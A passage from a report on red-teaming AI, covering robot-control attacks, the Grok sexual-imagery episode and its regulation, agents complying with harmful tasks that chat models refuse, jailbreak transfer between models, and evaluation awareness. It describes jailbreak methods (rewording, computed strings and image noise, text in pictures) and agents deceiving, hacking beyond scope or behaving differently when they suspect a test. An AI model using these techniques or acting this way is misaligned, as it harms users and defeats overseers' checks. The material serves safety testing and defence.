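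Testers therefore have to follow an attack through to its physical effect. Suppose someone tries to make a robot arm push a cup of hot coffee off a table. The test should record whether the model produced the movement, whether the robot's speed and force limits blocked it, whether the arm reached the cup and where the coffee landed. It should also include runs with an innocent command, because a robot will sometimes knock over a cup by accident. A spoken refusal doesn't show that the attack failed, since some agents on DTap carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it.

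Computed noise that works in an image file may fail when it is printed and photographed from an angle or in poor light, so testers need to repeat an attack at different distances and under different lighting. Simulations make this cheaper and safer, but they may model grip, weight and impact inaccurately. Testers should also measure how quickly a person can intervene. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second will travel 1.5 metres before it starts to brake if its operator takes one second to press the stop button.

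## What harm comes from the images, voices and video that AI makes?

Sexual images of real people are the best-documented harm from AI-made media. People also use cloned faces and voices for fraud and political deception. Models that interpret photographs can help someone identify a stranger or work out where a picture comes from. The totals quoted for these harms are usually estimates from samples, or counts of the cases someone happened to find.

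| Harm | Highest grade of evidence | Figures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of adults | Seen outside tests | Estimates in the millions for one episode | How many people had not consented |
| Sexual images of children | Seen outside tests | Counts of removed material, and one estimate | How much people make in private |
| Impersonation for fraud | Seen outside tests | Single cases, and totals for scam adverts of all kinds | How many used AI, and what victims lost |
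| Political deception | Seen outside tests | Single cases | Whether it changed anyone's vote |
| Identifying a stranger | Demonstrated | Results of demonstrations | How often people do it to cause harm |
| Locating a photograph | Demonstrated | Results of demonstrations | How much it adds to ordinary searching |

### Grok in January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), has a public account on the social network X. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes a new editing feature that let users alter photographs of real people with short, plain requests, such as to remove a woman's clothes. Users did not need a jailbreak, and the account posted the results in public.

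Interest in Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine. These totals are counts from a company that collects posts on X, but the number of sexualised images among them is an estimate.

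The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. From this sample, CCDH estimated that Grok had made 3,002,712 sexualised images, of which 23,338 showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

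If the sample was random and the labels were right, the larger figure is accurate to within about 1%. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age could matter more. If one in 250 of the sexualised adults was mislabelled as a child, about half of the 101 images would be mistakes, though some children could also have been missed.

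CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, and CCDH did not assess consent, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The three million images may therefore include consensual ones, and the 23,000 images of children may include legal ones. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, blurs the distinction between sexualised and illegal images when she writes that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material spread on X.

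Conger and colleagues made a separate, deliberately cautious estimate for the New York Times. They used two AI models to examine 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand and counted only sexualised images of women. They estimated that these made up 41% of posts, or 1.8 million images. Two groups using different methods and definitions both arrived at well over a million, which is good evidence of the scale. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the detection company Copyleaks found about one non-consensual sexualised image per minute on 31 December, whereas CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images per minute. Copyleaks examined only the stream of images it could see and called its figure conservative.

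### The response from X and the regulators

On 8 January, X restricted the Grok account's image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Storey reports in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that X said a week later the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that people could still make sexual images in private on Grok's app and website.

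Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, says xAI also introduced limits on the separate Grok service early in the year. But Tabahriti's *L'autorité britannique de régulation des médias affirme que des inquiétudes persistent* reports that Reuters later found Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described further material on the platform.

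Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and several countries banned Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, including a duty to update the risk assessment before any significant change to the service. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. It said it could not investigate how people made illegal images in the separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December.

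### What could a test before launch have found?

A single tester could probably have found the basic failure in an afternoon, using plain requests and photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. A fuller test would have tried the X account, the app and the website separately and varied the clothing, which would have exposed the gaps that remained after X's first repairs. It would also have checked where each picture ended up, because a test of the image model alone would have missed that the account published the results to a large social network.

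Testers could have asked what would happen if the feature became a craze, and whether X could switch it off quickly, even though they could not have predicted that demand would rise fourteenfold in nine days.

X may already have had the information, however. xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, TechSpot notes. Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. She cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports to the EU, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". If managers already knew what the feature would do, a red team's findings would have helped only if somebody had the power to delay the launch.

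### How developers test generators

Developers usually start with a list of forbidden categories, such as sexual content, violence and political persuasion. Testers write prompts for each one in both plain and disguised wording. They vary whether the subject is a celebrity, a private person or an invented character, and whether the user supplies a photograph. They also need harmless prompts that look risky, such as a swimwear catalogue or a medical diagram, to catch filters that block too much. OpenAI's September 2025 system card for its video generator Sora 2 reports both kinds of error, forbidden content let through and harmless content blocked.

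Most services use one filter to check the prompt and any uploaded picture, and another to check the finished image before the user sees it. If the first filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the second misses 5% of the resulting images, 0.5% get through. Out of a million harmful requests, 5,000 harmful images would reach users. The number could be higher, because a request subtle enough to pass the first filter may also produce an image that is harder for the second to recognise.

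Likeness is harder to control, because no one can tell from a picture whether its subject agreed. The same edit might be a joke between friends or an act of abuse. A developer can block all edits of real people's bodies, or ask for consent separately. At Sora 2's launch, OpenAI barred uploads of photographs of realistic people and let users record themselves and choose who could use their likeness. Testers can try to get round such a system with a lookalike, a description of a celebrity instead of a name, or someone else's recording. Grok failed a test in the Reuters experiment that was easier because the users had typed that the subject did not consent.

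OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, from August 2024, reports that testers found the model imitating users' voices without being asked. OpenAI responded by limiting the model to preset voices recorded with actors and adding a second program that stopped the reply if the voice no longer matched the chosen one. A voice match is easier to test than a speaker's consent, because the program has a known voice to compare with. These measures don't protect against other companies' cloning software, which is designed to copy any recording the user supplies.

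### Fraud and political deception

Fraudsters have already used convincing AI-made likenesses of real people to steal money. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-made versions of senior colleagues.

Fraud totals tend to include scams made without AI. In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reports that millions of deceptive adverts had drawn billions of views, and that some used AI-made or manipulated likenesses of public figures to promote investments. The Commission did not say how many did. Most people who see a scam advert send no money, so the number of views doesn't show how many people were defrauded. Meta rejected the findings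 and said it had removed 159 million scam adverts in a year, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. That figure depends on how hard Meta looked as well as on how many scams there were.

The evidence for political deception is equally strong. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The US Federal Communications Commission later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. It is much harder to establish whether the calls stopped anyone from voting.

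Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that a study by the research group AI Forensics identified more than 350 public figures in Grok's images, about a third of them political. The study's researcher, Paul Bouchaud, inferred that Grok had no apparent safeguards against images that could serve as propaganda. The images support that inference, but they don't show that people were deceived, because many could have been obvious jokes. To test for deception, researchers would have to show the images to people and ask what they believed.

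### Recognising a person or a place

A model can also do harm by interpreting a genuine photograph. In 2024, two Harvard students combined smart glasses with a face search engine and a language model, and showed that they could find strangers' names and addresses. The face search engine made the match, so a language model's refusal to name people would not have been enough to prevent it. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card describes a similar rule for sound, under which the model was trained not to identify speakers by their voices but could still attribute a famous quotation. Testers need cases where the model could identify someone only by face or voice, and cases where it could use other information, such as a name badge.

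In April 2025, users of OpenAI's o3 showed that it could often work out where a photograph was taken from details such as road markings, plants and buildings. A good test would use new, unpublished photographs with the location data removed and record how far each guess was from the right place. It should also give the same photographs to people with an ordinary search engine, to measure how much the model helps. Refusing all such requests would also block journalists, who use the same kinds of detail to check where footage comes from. Refusing only the harmful ones is difficult, because a photograph of a house doesn't show whether the person asking is a former partner trying to find the owner.

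### When a successful test is a crime

Greenberg reports in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, removed 426 AI-made pieces of it between January and October 2025. This is a minimum, because it counts only what the IWF's analysts found. It can't be compared with CCDH's 23,000, which is an extrapolation and covers sexualised images that may not all have been illegal. The IWF also reported that people had used Grok's app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

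AI-generated images of child sexual abuse can harm real children. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that offenders can use AI to depict children they know, and that a growing volume of such material could make it harder to identify real victims.

Making a child sexual abuse image with AI is a crime in the UK even if the purpose is to test a safeguard, so a red team could commit an offence by getting the most informative result, an image that the safeguard failed to block. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) says criminal liability prevented developers from testing whether their models could produce these images. Developers could run lawful tests instead, such as checking whether a generator recognises that a photograph shows a child and refuses even a harmless change of clothes. But these indirect tests leave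 doubt about how the model would respond to a request for an illegal image.

In November 2025, the government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers, who could include technology companies and child protection charities. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) shows that the proposal also covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The bill became law on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

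Not every section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force when it became law. The law firm Kingsley Napley, in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), gave 29 June as the date the Act would take effect. However, a published version of the Act marks a related section, on AI tools for generating child abuse images, as "prospective", which means not yet in force. A developer should therefore confirm that the testing defence is in force, and that the developer has authorisation, before relying on the defence.

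### The EU ban

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the ban covers a provider if generating such material is the system's purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. The ban can therefore apply to general image generators as well as apps sold for undressing people. A red team that repeatedly got the same banned output would have evidence that it is reproducible, so providers have a legal reason to test their systems and fix what they find.

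According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, providers need adequate technical safeguards before they can sell such systems in the EU, but what counts as adequate is still unsettled. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban on child abuse material allows a "without right" defence under national law, so testers' legal position may differ between countries.

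### Why refusals do not measure harm

A day after the EU's ban on AI "nudification" began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). If a well-guarded generator refuses a request, the user can go to one of these sites or run an open model at home with no filter. They can also make a harmless picture with one tool and alter it with another, and each tool would pass if tested alone.

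These harms were already occurring in 2023. In March of that year, the IWF found a guide to making child abuse images with a mainstream image model. Conger and colleagues note that one large forum hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people the same year. X also has a wider problem. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes posts there that advertise other tools for undressing people, and says X blocked his organisation's research into them.

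Refusals still matter, because more people make undressing images when it is easy. Undressing tools had existed for years before Grok offered one to everybody on X, and the number of images fell when X began to charge. Many of the people who used Grok for this would probably never have installed an open model.

A refusal rate cannot show how many victims a safeguard spares. Suppose 100,000 people each ask a service for one sexual image of someone they know, and it refuses 99% of them. The service produces 1,000 images. If one in ten of the people it refused then makes the image with another tool, that adds 9,900, for a total of 10,900. To estimate the safeguard's effect, researchers would need to track victims' reports and the number of images in circulation before and after the safeguard changes, across every service people might use.

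## Which lessons from testing chat models carry over?

Testers who move from chat models to agents, scientific systems and multimodal systems bring their old attacks, results and habits. Some of these still work, and others give false reassurance. Five things can carry over, and the evidence for each is different.

| What might carry over | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Refusals, from chat to action | Unreliable. Leading agents now refuse most plain requests on a computer, but models that control robots often do not |
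| Attacks, from one model to another | Common for written attacks. Rare for computed image noise, except between closely related models |
| Safeguards, from text to other inputs | Partial. Developers have to train and test for each medium |
| Results, from tests to real use | Weak. A model's suspicion of a test can push the result in either direction |
| Working methods | Mostly sound, but testers have to score actions and their effects as well as replies |

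### Refusals: from chat to action

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that a model may refuse a request in chat but attempt it as an agent. The researchers prepared 100 harmful requests, each with a chat version and a browser version. The chat version of one request asked for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version asked the agent to write that email to a particular address. They built 40 imitation websites to keep most of the agents' actions away from real people. GPT-4o judged whether each model or agent had attempted the harm.

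GPT-4o attempted 12 of the 100 harmful requests in chat and 74 as a browser agent. When people reworded the requests that the agent had refused, the agent's total rose to 98. An o1-preview agent attempted 13 at first and 63 after the rewording. Some agents apologized and then carried on with the task. These models are long out of date, and the figures count attempts, not completed harm.

Kumar and colleagues suggest two causes of this gap. Safety training mostly uses short conversations, while an agent also reads web pages and a record of its own actions. The training data may also contain few harmful requests that involve a browser. Longer input alone does not explain the gap, because only Gemini 1.5 became more compliant when the researchers put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) before the chat requests.

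Whether an agent refuses a harmful request may depend more on what it has read than on how much. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) measured how likely two small open models were to begin an answer with a refusal. For the larger model, the probability fell from 92% to 30% after it read a web page related to the harmful request, but only to 79% after an unrelated page. The test used requests that had already shown the effect, so it helps explain the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

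Comparisons between chat models and agents can also exaggerate how much less cautious agents are. A chat model may decline a request simply because it has no browser, and counting that as a safety refusal makes the model look more cautious than it is. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite only missing tools.

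Refusal rates varied widely in later tests. In *SafeArena* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of harmful web tasks, while one running on Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a web agent that complied with 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which its underlying model had refused in chat. By 2026, leading agents on the DTap platform refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests outside the platform's research tasks.

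Open models still show a clear gap between what they refuse in chat and what they do with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave five of them the same harmful requests with and without tools. The models refused 44% to 76% of the requests in chat, but with tools they made an unsafe call for 11% to 54% of the requests they had refused. Changing the developer's instructions affected the gap but didn't close it. The five include fairly small and old models, such as Mistral-7B, so these rates are a poor guide to the leading products. The biology agents in *BioVeil MATRIX* refused nothing, but that study did not test the same models in chat.

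The gap is also large for current models when they control a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, five dangerous tasks for a two-armed robot. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. Another was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The researchers kept the models and tasks the same and changed how the models responded.

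| How the model responded | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Gave a user written instructions | 73% |
| Wrote a plan after being told that it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote code to move a simulated robot | 25% |
| Moved the simulated robot's grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Did the same with a written list of the objects | 18% |
| Set the angles of the simulated robot's joints | 19% |

When six of the models were given the task of moving a real robot's grippers, they refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every written request but refused none of its trials on the robot.

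Much of this drop comes from models failing to foresee an accident. Four of the five tasks sound mundane, and the models never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in the 174 real runs where they complied with the burner task. They cited those hazards when asked in writing, so they had the knowledge but did not apply it. The doll task is better evidence about refusal itself. Given the same list of objects, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to stab the doll in every written test and tried to stab it in every simulated trial. But stabbing a doll injures nobody, and both Claude models agreed to it whenever a user asked for written instructions. The study also used only one wording per task.

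Computer-use agents can be more careful. *SEAM* (2026) tests whether they notice everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that they can detect only by combining two harmless facts. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 took the harmful action in at most 1.2% of cases. However, they completed only 35% to 88% of the harmless versions, depending on the model's settings and the type of task, so they may have avoided some harm by failing to finish.

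A developer can't use a chat model's refusal rate to predict how an agent will behave. The developer has to test the agent on the same requests with the agent's real tools, and repeat the test whenever those tools change.

### Attacks: from one model to another

Attacks that work on several models are dangerous because an attacker can prepare them on a model they control. Kumar and colleagues took a string of characters that other researchers had computed on smaller models and added it to the requests their agents had refused. The GPT-4o agent then attempted 15 of the 26 requests it had refused, but the Claude 3 Opus agent attempted only three of 89. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, written attacks that worked against robust models often also worked against weaker ones.

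Image attacks, by contrast, barely transferred between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models that read both images and text. They repeatedly adjusted an image's pixels to make a model more likely to give prepared harmful answers. This always worked on the model under attack, and a single image could jailbreak eight models attacked together. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared an image encoder or a language model with the target.

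The image attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models started out identical and one received extra training data, an image computed on the first partly worked on the second. It raised the second model's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the first. Images computed on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as a direct attack in most cases. Schaeffer and colleagues report that they made a serious effort to achieve broader transfer and mostly failed, but they do not claim it is impossible.

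One suggested reason that an image attack can work on some models and fail on others is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A written attack of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 160,000, has about 10^104 possible forms. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^1,900,000. With so many options, the search can easily find an image that exploits a peculiarity of one model, or of eight, but has no effect on another.

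*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, based on where the attack acts. Suppose a model turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x) and calculates its output as w · φ(x), where w is a set of weights. A second model stores the same information in a rotated form, Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the weights Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and an attack that changes x affects them equally.

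An attack that adds a change δ to a model's internal numbers does not carry over to a second model whose internal numbers differ by a rotation Q. The change shifts the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If the attacker chose the best δ for the first model and the rotation is random, the effect on the second is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large, where H is the length of the list of internal numbers. For a list of 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to move the output away from the attacker's goal as toward it.

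Language models all receive words as input, but the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested each use a different adapter, the component that converts an encoded image into numbers the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat image noise as closer to an attack on the internal numbers than to a written attack. Two of their experiments support this. Written attacks transferred between these models, with success rates from 0% to 100%, and so did attacks computed on the adapter's output instead of on the image. However, real models differ by more than a rotation, and the study did not cover models that process images and text together from the start.

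Both explanations could be right. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports images that do transfer. Its method limits the search, among other changes, which fits the idea that earlier searches had too much freedom. The result also means developers should not treat the 2024 failures as lasting protection.

Neither explanation gives much reason to expect a picture of readable words to fail on a new model, since any model that can read the words receives the same message. A red team should therefore test every model with written attacks that have worked on other models, both typed and shown in a picture. Computed images deserve most attention when a product uses a lightly modified open-weight model, because an attacker can download a closely related model and use it to prepare the image.

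### Safeguards: from text to other inputs

Microsoft's red team found that one model that reads images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers wrote the instructions on a picture (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). Later results were more mixed. Ford and colleagues found no clear overall effect of adding an image, and extra training helped VLGuard resist pictures of text.

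Safety training on text did not protect models against image noise computed to jailbreak them. Schaeffer and colleagues needed fewer than 500 adjustments to jailbreak each model, and about the same number whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. They also note that adapting a language model to read images can unintentionally remove some of its safety training. A developer that adds image input therefore has to repeat its text tests as well as test image inputs.

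Safeguards sometimes carry over without extra training. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, yet refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. All three are widely used, so the result may not hold for languages with less training data. A new language is also a smaller change than a new medium, because the model still receives text.

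### Results: from tests to real use

Some results hold outside a simulation. GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending-machine agent and then achieved all its goals against the live one. In the robot study, the models refused to move the grippers at nearly the same rate in simulation (19%) and on the real robot (18%), but their refusal rates for controlling the joints were 31% and 41% respectively. The real robot was in a laboratory, so this comparison does not show whether the models would behave the same way outside a test.

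Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this question hard to answer. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that as training went on, models more often said they suspected a test. They also found evidence that this suspicion reduced covert misbehaviour.

Sun and colleagues likewise assume that suspecting a test makes models more cautious, and warn that the refusal rates they measured may be too high. But suspicion can also make models less cautious. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in a constructed test of its abilities, which led it to try creative hacks outside the task's scope.

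Suspicion may also make little difference. *Trilemma* (2026) placed agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted. Among the agents that deceived others, the share that made false claims was the same whether or not they had voiced suspicion. Agents that voiced suspicion differed slightly from the rest in how often they deceived at all, but mostly because some models voiced suspicion more often than others. Only 34 of the deceptive agents had voiced suspicion, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

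Knowing how often a model suspects it is being tested is not enough to correct a test's result. Suppose a model suspects a test in 67% of scenarios, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Anthropic's Siren test, and never does in real use. If it misbehaves in 1% of the scenarios it suspects and 4% of the others, the measured rate is about 2%, half the real rate. If those two rates are swapped, the measured rate is about 3%, three times the real rate. The assumption that the model never suspects a test in real use may also be wrong, since Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after deciding that they were simulated.

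Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested is not a reliable way to find out. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) asked four models whether they were in a test or in real use. GPT-5.2 answered that it was a test seven times out of ten and was unsure three times. But the transcripts showed that models treated the question itself as a sign of a test, so their answers did not reveal what they would have thought without it. A model may also suspect a test and not say so.

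A better experiment changes one clue at a time, as Anthropic did when it reran its own incidents. Developers can also compare test results with records of real use. Until they do one of these, they should not assume that a low rate of misbehaviour in tests means a low rate in use, or that the rate in use must be higher than in tests.

### Working methods: Microsoft's eight lessons

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products in over 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from this work. All of them are still useful, though several need changes for newer systems.

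1. Understand what the system can do and where people will use it. Microsoft's testers begin with a possible harm and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. For an agent, they also need to know its permissions, since a model that can only draft a payment poses less risk than one that can send it. For a design tool, they need to know what someone could do with the design.

2. Simple attacks often work as well as computed ones. Kumar and colleagues found the same with agents: people's rewordings brought GPT-4o's total to 98 requests, while the computed string brought it to 89. But this is not a reason to rely on human testers alone, because GPT-Red later did far better than people on indirect prompt injection.

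3. Red-teaming is not benchmarking, because a red team can discover harms that nobody has yet defined. Microsoft's testers connected a jailbroken language model to ordinary speech software and produced a system that could try to scam people in spoken conversation. A benchmark of the model's written answers would have missed how the parts worked together.

4. Automation helps testers cover more ground. It also lets them repeat an attack to see how often it works. With agents, they have to reset the accounts and files between attempts, or one attack will affect the next. Automation helps less in a laboratory, where an experiment may take weeks and use up materials.

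5. People remain essential. Microsoft found that AI judges could recognise hate speech but were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science. This applies most strongly to research agents, whose claims need outside checks. Of nine research systems that Ding and colleagues classed as running in a closed loop, only one validated its results externally within that loop, and it predates language-model agents.

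6. Harms such as bias are common but hard to measure. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's testers ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand, because a single picture shows very little. This approach suits synthetic media well. Some of the harm that agents cause is easier to measure, since a program can check whether money has left an account.

7. Language models add new security risks and make old ones worse. In one video-processing application, testers found an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal systems with a specially made file. The OpenClaw vulnerability was a similar case, so the lesson clearly holds for agents.

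8. The work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks more expensive. This works for a hosted assistant that the developer can update overnight. It works much less well for open-weight models, which nobody can recall, or for a robot or biological design that could cause irreversible harm on its first failure. Those systems need more testing before release.

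Threat descriptions also need to change. Microsoft's template lists the system, the person whose behaviour the testers imitate, the methods, the weakness and the impact. That person can be an attacker or an ordinary user, so the template covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and many accidents. But it has no separate entry for the agent's own goal. In the Hugging Face attack, no malicious user directed the agents, and their own reasoning explained much of what happened.

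Scoring changes the most. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that most tests for harmful content examine a model's responses to a set of prompts. That is not enough for agents, whose replies may not match their actions. Kumar and colleagues scored more than the reply, but for harmful interactions their judge still relied on the agent's thoughts and descriptions of its own actions. Sun and colleagues used video as well as transcripts for tests on the real robot. A red team needs similar evidence for software agents: the permissions at the start, every tool call, and the state of the accounts and files afterwards.
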